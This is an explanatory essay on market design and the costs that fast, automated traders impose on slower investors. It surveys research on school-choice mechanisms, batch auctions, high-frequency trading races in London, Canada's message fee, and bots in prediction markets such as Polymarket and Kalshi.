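Ana lists her real preferences. Ben works out that he would lose Birch to Carla, so he puts Ash first and gets it ahead of Ana. Ana's child had the highest priority at Birch, but Carla took that place in the first round, so the child goes to Cedar, Ana's last choice.

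In 2005, Boston voted to switch to a method in which every place stays provisional until the end. If a child loses her first choice, she applies to her second, and that school must take her over any child with lower priority, no matter how either child ranked it. Ben can now safely put Birch first. He loses it to Carla and gets Ash, as before. Ana loses Ash to Ben, applies to Birch and displaces Carla, who goes to Cedar. The new method is strategy-proof, meaning no family can do better by misstating its preferences.

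Pathak and Sönmez prove that strategic families do at least as well under the old rules as under the new ones if they coordinate on the outcome that suits them best. This may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the change and asked for more help for parents to make informed choices. Under the old rules, a family that learned to be strategic could only gain, and the other strategic families could only lose. An AI agent that worked out the best list would have had the same effect. Under the new rules, an agent can still help a family find out which schools are good, but the family can't gain by misstating its preferences.

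However, strategy-proof rules do not help every honest family. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) found that in large school systems where many children share the same priority, many honest students can prefer the Boston mechanism. This could happen, for example, if strategic families avoid a popular school, leaving more of its places for the honest families who apply anyway.

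### How a batch auction works

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges replace the continuous order book with an auction every tenth of a second or so. During each interval, traders send, change or withdraw orders without seeing anyone else's new ones. At the end, the exchange adds up how many shares people would buy and sell at each price, and picks the price at which the most shares can trade. All trades happen at that price. If one side has too many orders at that price, the exchange fills the same fraction of each.

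Suppose these orders arrive in one interval:

| Order | Price limit | Shares | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana buys | at most $10.03 | 100 | 100 |
| Firm A buys | at most $10.01 | 200 | 200 |
| Firm B buys | at most $9.98 | 100 | 0 |
| Firm C sells | at least $9.99 | 100 | 100 |
| Firm D sells | at least $10.01 | 300 | 150 |
| Firm E sells | at least $10.01 | 100 | 50 |

At $10.01, buyers want 300 shares and sellers offer 500, so 300 can trade. At $10.00 or $10.02, only 100 could. The price is therefore $10.01, and Ana pays that even though she would have paid $10.03. Firm C sells everything it offered because it would have accepted a lower price. That leaves 200 shares for Firms D and E, which each sell half of what they offered, regardless of which sent its order first. The exchange then publishes the result, and unfilled orders can wait for the next auction.

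Batching gives the owner of an out-of-date offer time to withdraw it. Suppose one trading firm reacts 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than another, and the slower firm has an offer standing when news arrives. In a continuous order book, the faster firm can always trade on the offer before the slower firm withdraws it. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the slower firm can usually withdraw the offer before the auction. The faster firm can exploit the offer only if the news arrives so late that the slower firm can't react before the auction but the faster firm can. That window lasts 100 microseconds, or 0.1% of the interval, so if news arrives at random times, the speed advantage matters one time in a thousand, and few firms would pay much for it.

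This doesn't help Ana, who needs minutes to withdraw an offer, but competition between snipers protects her. Suppose she is offering 100 shares at $10.02 when news makes them worth $10.10, so a sniper could make $8 at her expense. In an auction, several firms see the news and none can win by being first. A firm that bids $10.05 loses to one that bids $10.06, so the price Ana receives rises to nearly $10.10, even though she hasn't changed her offer.

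That protection works only if at least two bidders know what the shares are worth. Batching removes the advantage of trading faster, but not the advantage of interpreting news better. If the news is a footnote in the company's accounts that only Ben's agent understands, the agent can bid $10.02 without competition, and Ana still loses her $8. A longer interval between auctions would give other bidders more time to read the footnote but wouldn't make them better at understanding it.

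### Taiwan gives up its auctions

If sniping is as costly as Budish and colleagues think, batch auctions should narrow spreads. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs like batch auctions would cut the cost of trading on the London Stock Exchange by 17%, but they calculated this from data on a market that trades continuously. The best evidence from a market that has tried both systems comes from Taiwan.

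The Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only major market to run batch auctions throughout the trading day, which it did until it switched to a continuous order book on March 23, 2020, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Before the switch, it had shortened the time between auctions in steps, including a cut from 10 seconds to 5 in December 2014, which Tseng (2024) studied in *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality, and Trading Volume*.

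Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks with similar stocks in Korea, which made no such switch. Because the change came as the pandemic began, they left out the worst months by comparing November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020. To estimate adverse selection, they measured how far the price moved against the maker in the 15 seconds after each trade.

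| Measure | Change in Taiwan relative to Korea |
|---|---|
| Adverse selection | +36.4% |
| Rest of the spread (makers' other costs and profits) | −10.9% |
| Total spread that takers paid | +5.1% |
| Trading volume | +5.8% |
| Volatility | +5.4% |

Adverse selection rose, as the theory predicts, and it rose most in the stocks that traded most often. In the least-traded third of stocks, other trading costs fell enough to offset the rise, so the total cost of trading did not change.

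The rise in the total is less certain than the rise in adverse selection. The estimates for the two parts, about +1.7 and −1.9 basis points, imply a slight fall in the total, but the direct estimate is a rise of 1.1 basis points. The auctions also had no quoted spread, so Indriawan and colleagues had to construct one from unfilled orders. By their figures, the switch added about 6 New Taiwan dollars to the cost of buying NT$100,000 of shares, compared with a tax of NT$300 on selling them.

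Citadel Securities (2022), in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same event. Citadel Securities is a large market maker, so it has a stake in the answer. It compared the year before the switch with the year after, using Hong Kong as the control. The number of shares on offer near the market price rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, and short-term volatility fell by about 18% relative to Hong Kong. It estimated that investors saved between NT$550 million and NT$1.36 billion a year.

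That saving is only 0.08 to 0.2 basis points of the value traded, based on Citadel Securities' own figures for volume and price. The evidence for it is also weaker than the Korean comparison, because Citadel Securities inferred the change in spreads from the change in volatility. But Citadel Securities counted orders at five price levels, while Indriawan and colleagues looked only at the best prices, where they found slightly fewer shares. Large investors often need more shares than the best price offers, so they may have gained from the switch even if small investors paid a little more.

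The Taiwanese auctions also lasted about 5 seconds, fifty times longer than the proposed tenth of a second. According to The Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024), on the day of the switch the exchange also introduced new order types, such as orders to buy at whatever price is available, which may have caused some of the effects.

### Auctions beside the order book

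In Europe, traders can choose between batch auctions and continuous order books. The exchange operator Cboe launched auctions there in 2015 and in the US in 2022, according to Cboe's *How Periodic Auctions Enhance Trading in Europe and the U.S* (2023). The European auctions are very short and start when a trader triggers one, rather than at fixed intervals as Budish and colleagues propose.

Batch auctions' share of trading in European shares doubled from 3.1% in 2022 to 6.2% in 2025, while the share of continuous trading with visible orders fell from 54.4% to 44.6%, according to the *SMSG advice to ESMA on its Call for Evidence* (2026). The Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, which advises the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, thinks the auctions may have grown partly because they last a random length of time, which removes the advantage of speed. But it also warns that some of the shift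 may be temporary, because markets were unusually volatile in 2022 and traders prefer continuous trading in volatile times.

Regulation is another possible reason for the growth of auctions. In 2018, the EU began limiting dark trading, in which nobody can see the orders before they trade, and auctions grew soon afterwards. *Periodic auctions*, by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examines some people's suspicion that dark trading had just moved to auctions. The EU's limits can't fully explain the recent growth, because auctions have grown at a similar pace in the UK since it dropped its cap on dark trading.

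The limits also make it hard to tell how the auctions affect trading costs. In a 2021 draft, *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*, Zhang and Ibikunle found that the auctions reduced adverse selection and partly offset the harm that the limits did to liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. The published version, *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, instead associates the auctions with a significant decline in liquidity, so the research is weak support for either side.

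There is even less evidence on private investors. They can trade only on the markets their brokers offer, and the Stakeholder Group has asked ESMA to study their results separately. The growth of auctions doesn't show whether these investors can check that they got a fair deal, which BETTER FINANCE (2026), a federation that represents retail investors, says is the main question for them.

Collecting orders for a while before filling them doesn't by itself stop programs from trading ahead of people, as cryptocurrency markets show. Ethereum, a blockchain, adds a block of transactions every twelve seconds but processes the transactions in each block one after another. A program that sees Ana's order waiting can pay to buy just ahead of her and sell to her at a higher price. CoW Protocol, a trading service, groups orders into batches and lets competing firms bid to fill them. Orders in a batch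 that swap the same two tokens get the same price, so paying to go first within the batch gains nothing.

Longer intervals can also do harm. Many crypto exchanges use automated pools that set prices by formula and can't withdraw a price when it goes out of date. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), which models one-second batches on Ethereum, cites a finding by Milionis and colleagues that faster blocks reduce losses for the people who fund these pools.

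### The cost of waiting

Traders in a batch auction have to wait for it to end, and some orders then go unfilled. In *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, Aldridge (2026) builds a model in which these costs outweigh the benefits. If *N* traders arrive at random during an interval of length *T*, they wait *T*/2 on average, so the total waiting cost is *N* · *C* · *T*/2, where *C* is the average cost of waiting per unit of time. The risk of an unfilled order also keeps some people from trading. When trading is moderately busy and adverse selection is limited, she ranks dark pools first and batch auctions last, behind continuous order books.

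With an auction every tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, which Ana would not notice. Aldridge accepts that shorter intervals would reduce the cost. Her ranking is also based on traders' total gain, with prices treated as transfers between them. If Ana pays a dollar more and a sniper receives it, the total stays the same. So even if the ranking is right, it doesn't show whether slow traders lose.

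The best interval between batch auctions is probably of moderate length. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) says that prices go out of date during long intervals and that very short ones leave some room for sniping. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) reports that Jusselin and colleagues estimated the best length from Euronext data and concluded that auctions often do better than continuous order books.

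Large traders hold back in each auction to avoid moving the price against themselves, and they hold back more when another auction will follow soon. *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?* (Du and Zhu, 2017) studies this cost, which is separate from sniping. Less frequent auctions encourage large traders to trade more at once, but delay their response to news. The best auction frequency matches the frequency of news if news is scheduled, but can be much higher than that if news comes at random. The paper's calibration suggests that auctions seconds or even minutes apart could suit small companies' shares, which have fewer investors and less news.

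*Toward a Fully Continuous Exchange* (Kyle and Lee, 2017) proposes a way to deal with sniping without making anyone wait for an auction. Traders would buy and sell gradually, at rates they choose, and the price would adjust continuously to balance the two sides. Suppose Ana is selling one share per second when good news arrives. A sniper who reacts ten microseconds before its rivals can buy only a hundred-thousandth of a share before they start to bid up the price. But Ana can't sell 100 shares at once. This design is compatible with batch auctions, and a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets* presents Budish's later work, which extends batch auctions to gradual trading.

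### Why exchanges keep the race

Citadel Securities notes that 19 of the world's 20 largest stock markets already traded continuously before Taiwan switched. This might be because continuous trading works better. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* summarizes another explanation, from Budish, Lee and Shim, that exchanges make money by selling speed.

Trading firms pay exchanges for the fastest data and for space to put their computers next to the exchange's own. Both are worth much less without a race to trade first, so an exchange that ended the race would lose some of its income. A new exchange has no such income to lose, but if it succeeded with batch auctions, established exchanges could copy it and compete away its profits, so it has little reason to pay the cost of starting up.

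The Taiwanese results suggest that trading fees give exchanges another reason to keep continuous trading, because sniping creates more trades to charge fees on. Indriawan and colleagues think the extra volume after the switch probably came from sniping, and that it more than replaced the business of any investors who left because of higher costs. Budish puts more weight on exchanges' income from data and speed than on trading fees.

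Incentives may not fully explain why exchanges haven't adopted batch auctions. Jagannathan found that auctions a minute apart would make stock price crashes much less severe, and called for carefully designed market experiments to find out why exchanges don't use them and what researchers may be missing. Indriawan and colleagues are cautious about forcing exchanges to switch, because they can't predict how makers' other costs would change. When Cboe got permission to run batch auctions in the US, it planned to keep its continuous order book open beside them, so it would not have to give up income from either.

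## What fast trading costs slower investors in stock and futures markets

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping added about 5 pence to the cost of a £1,000 order on the London Stock Exchange in 2015, too little for most private investors to notice. In Canada, private investors' costs rose by a similar amount when a new fee made some of the fastest traders cut back their activity. So fast traders seem to raise slower investors' costs in some ways and lower them in others. The net effect depends on how the fast traders make their money and on whether the slower investor posts offers or accepts them.

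### How to count races

An exchange's public records show who traded, but not who tried to trade and arrived too late, so a race looks like any other trade. Aquilina and colleagues identified races using the exchange's internal messages, which include failed attempts to buy, sell or withdraw an offer. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain about 2.2 billion of these messages, covering the 350 largest companies on the exchange over 43 trading days from August to October 2015.

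In the study, a race requires at least two traders to act on the same share at the same price and time. Either they all try to accept an offer, or some try to accept it while others try to withdraw it. At least one must succeed and at least one must fail.

The hard part was defining "the same time". The exchange typically takes about 150 microseconds to process a sniper's order and report the result, and the fastest firms need at least another 29 microseconds to respond. If a second order arrives 100 microseconds after the first, its sender can't have been reacting to the first. Both traders were probably reacting to something else, such as a jump in the price of a futures contract. Aquilina and colleagues therefore counted two messages as simultaneous if the gap between them was shorter than the exchange's processing time plus 29 microseconds, up to a limit of 500 microseconds.

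"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found an average of 537 races a day between traders trying to act on the same price in each FTSE 100 share, about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, two would land within 500 microseconds of each other only about four times a day, so very few of the races can be coincidences. The winner was most often ahead by just 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because it went through a slightly slower part of the exchange's system. The races in a typical FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet they accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

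### Who wins and who gets sniped

Six firms won 82% of the races. Of the offers accepted in races, these firms took about 80% but had posted only 42%. Everyone else had posted the other 58%.

Four of the six firms mostly sniped, accepting about five times as much in races as they supplied. The other two supplied more than they accepted and made 61% of all successful withdrawals. About a third of the value traded in races came from one of the four snipers accepting an offer posted by someone outside the top six. The messages identify trading firms but not their customers, so they don't show how many of those offers belonged to private investors.

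Makers lost about 18 pence on every £1,000 of offers accepted in a race, measured against the price ten seconds later, and earned about 2 pence per £1,000 on their other trades. Being fast gave a maker little protection. The top six firms tried to withdraw in about 35% of the races that involved their offers, and everyone else in about 8%, but a sniper won nine races in ten. When sniped, the top six lost 17 pence per £1,000 and the others lost 19. Over all their offers, in races or not, the top six lost about 1 penny per £1,000 and the others about 3.

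Suppose Ana wants £1,000 of shares. If she accepts the best offer to sell, she pays about 32 pence more than the midpoint. If she posts an offer to buy and does as well as the average maker outside the top six, she loses about 3 pence. Posting looks much cheaper, even with snipers, but only if someone sells to her. If the price rises first, she has to pay more or go without. She would probably also do worse than those makers, since many of them trade by computer too.

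### Five pence on £1,000

The average race was worth only about £2 to the winner, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the cost to investors by dividing all race profits by the value of all trading outside races, which gave 0.53 basis points, or 5.3 pence on £1,000. At that rate, someone who invested £1,000 every month would pay about 64 pence a year.

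Aquilina and colleagues expect ending the races to cut the cost of trading at once by 17%, or about 5.3 of the 32 pence that Ana pays. This assumes that market makers pass on the whole saving, as they would in a perfectly competitive market. Aquilina and colleagues say ordinary households needn't worry about the cost of the races when they plan their savings.

The cost of fast trading matters more to large investors. A fund that trades £1 billion of shares would pay about £53,000, and savers bear some of that through their pensions. If other exchanges resemble London, traders win about $5 billion a year worldwide from races to trade shares first.

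The estimate depends on how a race is defined. If messages must arrive within 50 microseconds of each other, the cost falls to about 2 pence on £1,000, and ending the races would save 7%. If the window is 3 milliseconds, the cost is about 13 pence and the saving 42%. The longer window includes races between firms with less advanced equipment, but some of the later messages may be responses to the earlier ones. Whatever the window, the estimate leaves out traders who see that the offer has gone and don't send an order.

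### Canada charges by the message

Until April 2012, Canada's market regulator recovered its costs by charging for trades. It then began to charge for messages as well, including every new order, change and cancellation. The new fee cost market makers the most, because they keep adjusting their offers as news comes in. The average message-heavy trader on the Toronto Stock Exchange sent 250,000 messages a day and took part in about 5,000 trades. The fee turned out to be about 0.022 cents a message, or $55 a day for such a trader. But nobody knew the amount beforehand, and the message-heavy traders cut their messages by about 30%.

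Canada was a good place to study the effects on private investors because brokers there had to send these investors' orders to public markets. Brokers in some other countries can fill them in-house, sometimes at slightly better prices. *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012) found that spreads across the market widened by 13% after the change. Private investors paid 9% more to trade when they accepted existing offers, and 30% fewer of their orders to trade immediately went through.

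Those figures come from a later version of a paper first posted in 2012, and an earlier draft reached a different conclusion. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, reported that spreads rose by 9% but found no significant change in what private investors paid to accept offers. Here are that draft's averages, converted to cents per $1,000 traded:

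| | March 2012 | April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors' cost of accepting an offer | 70 | 73 |
| Private investors' loss when someone accepted their offer | 41 | 49 |
| Institutions' cost of accepting an offer | 57 | 62 |
| Institutions' loss when someone accepted their offer | 33 | 41 |

The losses on posted offers are the difference between the trade price and the price five minutes later. They don't include the exchange's payment to traders who post offers, which was about 15 cents per $1,000 on a typical share.

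In January 2015, *The Impact of High Frequency Traders on Retail and Institutional Traders* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2015) reported that the cost of accepting offers had stayed the same for private investors. That result later changed, probably by January 2018, when a library record dates a version under the present title. Malinova and colleagues don't explain the change in their abstract. But their estimate of the rise in the spread for the whole market also went from 9% to 13%, which suggests that they changed their data or method rather than only re-examining private investors.

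In both versions, private investors did worse after the fast traders pulled back, but the versions differ on how. In the 2013 draft, the harm came from posting offers. Measured against the day's closing price, private investors' losses on posted offers grew from 16 to 52 cents per $1,000, while institutions' gains from accepting offers grew from 32 to 72 cents. Some of the money private investors lost may have gone directly to institutions. Malinova and colleagues had expected no effect on slow traders' posted offers, because fast traders snipe those offers whether or not they are paying a fee.

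The draft compares two months and has no control market, so anything else that changed in Canada in April 2012 could have affected the results. It does adjust for stock market volatility, using an American index. It also cites Lepone and Sacco, who found a similar widening of spreads on a smaller Canadian exchange over 19 months.

### Small traders in S&P 500 futures

The Canadian and London figures cover shares. Andrei Kirilenko, then chief economist of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and his co-authors studied futures. Their study, known for its findings on small traders, covers only October 2010 and a single contract whose value follows the S&P 500. According to IR Impact's *Retail investors lose most in trade with high-frequency traders, study shows*, 65 high-frequency firms made $23 million that month at other traders' expense.

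The study sorted the firms into aggressive, mixed and passive. The aggressive firms, which mostly accept offers that others have posted, made $3.49 per contract trading with small traders and $1.92 trading with institutions. A contract was worth about $58,000 at the time, so small traders lost about 6 cents per $1,000 traded, close to the London figure. Many of the small traders who lost money to these firms had probably posted the offers that the firms accepted.

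Aggressive firms earned an average of $45,267 a day, while passive firms, which mostly post offers, earned $2,461. That gap doesn't fit easily with the simplest sniping model, in which making the market and sniping are equally profitable. The high earnings went to a few established firms, and newer ones often left, so there may not have been enough competition to close the gap.

The headline about retail investors is true only for losses per contract, because most of the $23 million came from a group the study calls opportunistic traders, who lost $2.49 per contract to the aggressive firms. These losses are relative, so they don't show what small traders would have paid in a market without fast firms.

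### Posting offers and picking them off

The Canadian fee fell mainly on firms that post offers. The message-heavy traders did 74% of their trading by posting offers, and their offers were part of nearly half of all trades. Snipers had much less reason to leave than these firms did, because a sniper can wait for an offer to go out of date and then send a single order. This was close to the worst combination for ordinary investors, because the fee discouraged the fast traders who compete to offer good prices and did much less to deter those who trade against outdated ones.

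Rain has nearly the opposite effect. Trading firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, which is faster than cable, but heavy rain interrupts the signal. Firms with microwave links then lose their head start, while market makers can keep posting offers. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) studied such interruptions from the early 2010s and found that adverse selection and trading costs both fell, as the rule *h* = *pJ* predicts.

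The two results are compatible because fast traders who post offers make trading cheaper for people who accept them, while fast traders who snipe make it more expensive. For Ana the two effects may be similar in size. In Canada, after fast traders' messages were cut by only 30%, the 70 cents per $1,000 that private investors paid rose by 9%, or about 6 cents. Sniping in London cost about 5 pence per £1,000 in total. The figures come from different markets and years, but they make it unlikely that a private investor who only accepts offers would gain if both kinds of fast trader disappeared.

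Brogaard and Garriott (2019), in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, found the same benefit when fast traders arrived. As 11 high-frequency firms began trading on Alpha, a new Canadian exchange, over four years, other traders' costs there fell and spreads narrowed toward those on the older Toronto exchange. In the sniping model, by contrast, the number of fast firms doesn't affect the spread. The difference may arise because real fast firms charge different amounts for making a market, so a newcomer can undercut the rest, or because a new exchange starts with so few market makers that each arrival helps.

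People who post offers are at greater risk, because sniping costs them money directly. But judging by the 2013 Canadian draft, they don't clearly gain when fast market makers leave either, possibly because fast market makers constantly update their offers to reflect news. When they update less, a private investor who sets a price by looking at the others on the screen is copying outdated prices.

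For personal agents, it therefore matters which side of the trade an agent takes, even when the agents are equally fast and clever. An agent that snipes listings like Ana's camera hurts sellers without agents, but one that lists Ben's old camera slightly below everyone else's price helps buyers without agents.

### Slow price feeds

US exchanges sell direct feeds of their prices, and a slower public feed combines the prices from all of them. Some trading venues use the public feed to set the price of a trade, so a private investor might buy at a price that fast traders already know is out of date.

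An out-of-date price can also be wrong in a slower investor's favor. If the true price has just risen by a cent, she buys for a cent less than the true price. In *How Rigged Are Stock Markets?*, Bartlett and McCrary (2019) tested this with trades in large US companies in 2015 and 2016. On average, traders who accepted offers did very slightly better at the slow feed's prices than they would have at the fast feeds' prices.

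Ana could still do worse than that average, because a fast trader can choose when to trade with her and would choose the moments when the old price is wrong in the trader's favor. We can't tell how often this happens just by measuring how often the two feeds disagree, because many of the differences are too brief for anyone to exploit, as Aquilina and colleagues point out about an earlier comparison of the feeds.

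### Large orders

Ana's 100 shares usually fit within the best offer, so the spread is nearly her whole cost. A pension fund that wants a million shares has to buy them in small pieces over hours or days, and its main risk is that the price will rise before it finishes. Menkveld (2015), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, argues that this is why narrower spreads have probably helped private investors but not necessarily institutions.

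When fast traders notice that someone keeps buying, they can buy too, which makes the price rise sooner, and then sell later at a higher price. Hirschey (2013), in *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?*, used data from 2009, when fast traders did 40% of the trading on the Nasdaq exchange. When they bought by accepting existing offers to sell, other investors tended to buy soon afterwards. The pattern was stronger when the other investors were likely to be in a hurry, such as just after the market opened. This is consistent with fast traders predicting other people's orders, but it could also mean that both groups were responding to the same news and the fast traders reacted sooner.

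The Canadian fee gives a better test. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) confirmed that spreads widened after the fee, but found that large institutional orders moved the price less. The improvement was greatest for institutions whose trades seemed well informed. According to an earlier summary of the paper, about two-thirds of the competition that large orders had faced from fast traders came from market makers reversing trades they had just made. For example, a fast trader that sells 1,000 shares to a fund and then has to buy 1,000 to replace them is bidding against the fund, which is still buying. The other third came from fast traders spotting the order and trading in the same direction.

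*Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2020) concludes that, overall, the fee raised costs for small, uninformed trades and lowered them for large, informed ones. The paper describes this as a larger subsidy from uninformed traders to informed ones. A fund that knows a share is worth more than its price profits at the expense of whoever sells to it. Fast traders who detect the fund's order push the price up earlier, so the fund makes less and the next ordinary seller gets more. Harming an informed fund therefore doesn't always harm Ana, though it may if the fund manages her pension.

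The two groups of researchers disagree about institutions. Malinova and colleagues found that the cost of institutional trades rose by almost 29% after the fee when the institutions accepted offers. Both findings could be true, because an institution that accepts offers pays the wider spread on every piece of its order, while one that mostly posts them doesn't. The price it pays could also move less during the order even as the spread widened. But the difference is too large to say safely whether institutions as a whole gained or lost from the fast traders.

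### Before the speed race

All these studies look at changes within markets that computers already ran. Earlier evidence is more favorable to fast trading. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, in a study that Malinova and colleagues cite, found that after the New York Stock Exchange automated the posting of its prices in 2003, algorithmic trading increased and trading became cheaper. According to Aquilina and colleagues, though, most of the fall in trading costs seems to have happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms were not yet competing over anything finer than thousandths of a second, so investors got much of the benefit of computers before the race reached millionths.

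The fall in trading costs may also be smaller than it looks. Traders now split their orders into many small pieces, and a small piece costs less to trade than a large order did. Using data from the US and Norway, Klova and Ødegaard (2019) looked for measures that such changes in technology wouldn't distort, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Equity trading costs have fallen less than commonly thought*. This problem doesn't affect an investor who trades £1,000 at a time, since an order that small rarely needs splitting.

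### Old data

The London messages are eleven years old, the Canadian data are fourteen and the futures data sixteen. Taiwan's switch to continuous trading in 2020 provides newer evidence that sniping raises adverse selection, but it doesn't show how often races happen or who wins them. Aquilina and colleagues estimated worldwide winnings of $7 billion for 2020 by applying the relationships they found in the 2015 data to the higher trading volume and volatility of the pandemic.

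The cost could have risen or fallen since then. By 2021, firms were competing over billionths of a second, but in the sniping model faster equipment doesn't by itself widen the spread. The spread would widen if there were more news that computers could act on. In 2015 a typical trigger was a price change in a related market, which any program could read. If AI systems can now react as quickly to a court ruling or a company's accounts, many more events could start a race, and *b*, the rate of news in the model, would rise. Any regulator could check whether the cost has changed by repeating the London study, since the method needs only an exchange's messages, including the failed ones, with precise enough timestamps.

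## How casual traders fare against automated ones in prediction markets

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 32 cents therefore implies a probability of about 32%, and anyone who thinks the event is less likely than that can buy the other side, "No", for about 68 cents.

The largest of these markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, offer a close test of what happens to people without agents. Individuals trade there in the same order book as professional firms and bots, and anyone with some technical skill can connect an AI agent. Every contract ends up worth $1 or nothing, so researchers can work out what each trade made or lost. Before fees, any money a trader makes comes from other traders.

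### Winners post offers, losers accept them

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Among users who made a profit, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted offers, and unsuccessful ones mostly accepted them. Most users lost money. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino reported figures from the study that put the share at about 69%, while a later summary in Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026) suggests about 60%.

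The concentration of profits is less striking given how concentrated the money is. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts make up 79.2% of financial participation, so a few accounts would take most of the profits even if nobody had any skill. Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people, because one person may use several and several people may share one, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out.

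Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, anonymized records of trading in its US election markets in the month before the 2024 vote. The more people traded, the better they did:

| Trades made | Share of traders | Share of volume | Return per dollar traded, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
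| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Much of the 55.9% loss comes from how the election turned out. In the main presidential market, one-time traders put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost. They paid an average of 43.8 cents for a contract, and 27.5% of their contracts paid out. If Harris had won, the other 72.5% would have paid out, and the average one-time bet would have made a large profit.

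Crane and Strumpf estimate that the side people took explains about half of the gap in return per dollar between one-time traders and the rest. They warn against treating the other half as a benefit of trading more. People may stop after a bad first bet, which leaves them among the one-time traders. Active traders also buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly, which raises their volume and pulls their return per dollar toward zero.

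In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) used Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found average returns of −31.46% for takers and −9.64% for makers. Both averages can be negative because they count every contract equally, regardless of price. Suppose Ana, a taker, pays 5 cents for a contract that wins 3% of the time, and a maker pays 95 cents for the other side. Ana loses 40% on average and the maker gains about 2%, so their average return is −19%, even though every cent Ana loses goes to the maker.

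Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, cite Kalshi's statement that big institutional market makers account for only about 5% of bid matches. The rest come from more than 2,000 smaller ones, some of them individuals. But on Polymarket, the traders who lose the most also act as market makers, according to the Investments & Wealth Review summary. Someone who posts offers by hand and withdraws them too late could easily be among them.

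### Bots, or just busy traders

Joshua Della Vedova, a finance researcher, tried to separate bots from human traders in a study of 222 million trades. He counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made at least 1,000 in total. Trade count is only a proxy for automation, since a person can trade often and a program can trade just once. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, private traders in the study picked the right side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots were right 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

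Silverman and colleagues applied the same definition to every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025. Bots as a group made $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount, because the money only moved between traders. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts that each made over $100,000, while most bots lost money.

A threshold of 1,000 trades over more than a year could count a keen human as a bot. In *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, Armani (2026) used a stricter test for the heaviest bots, which few people could meet by hand. It required at least 10,000 trades in a month, on 20 or more days and in 20 or more different hours of the day. The heaviest bots and a more loosely defined group of active bots together accounted for 55% of volume in contracts on five-minute cryptocurrency price moves and 62% in fifteen-minute ones. Casual and regular traders accounted for only 4–5%.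 In contracts lasting four hours or more, bots accounted for 31% of volume and casual and regular traders for 41%. Armani did not measure which traders profited.

More recent data also suggest that the winners are automated. For a week in October 2026, *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) followed accounts it had identified as likely skilled traders. The 971 that traded made 3.4 million purchases and sales, an average of more than 400 a day each. None of these studies can distinguish AI agents from ordinary trading programs.

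Some of the bots' profit comes from speed. On Polymarket, a trader who can buy "Yes" for 48 cents and "No" for 49 is certain to get $1 for 97 cents. Bots look for such gaps. They also accept out-of-date offers on cryptocurrency contracts when the price moves on a larger exchange. Order delays on Polymarket and Crypto.com can slow down this kind of race. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* cites an estimate of about $40 million in arbitrage profits on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to 'bot-like' bettors* reports that the biggest arbitrage accounts appeared to be bots. The money came from people whose offers were mispriced, who were not necessarily casual traders.

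In Della Vedova's study, about 70% of the bots' advantage came from buying earlier in a contract's life. Bots bought more than eight days before the outcome, on average, and casual traders about three days before, when the price often already reflected the news. Someone who pays 85 cents for a likely winner is usually right, but earns only 15 cents each time and has to be right more than 85% of the time to profit. Ana could buy five days earlier without any special equipment, but she would have to know which contracts to buy before the news made it obvious.

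### What people lose without any help from bots

Bettors lost money long before there were AI agents. *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book* (2016), a study of earlier prediction markets, found that about 5% of traders lost more than $400, while fewer than 1% made more than that. Polymarket users lose at roughly the same rate as online gamblers who use ordinary bookmakers, according to a Washington Post analysis described in FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026). Bookmakers set the odds in their own favor, so people can lose this often without competing against bots.

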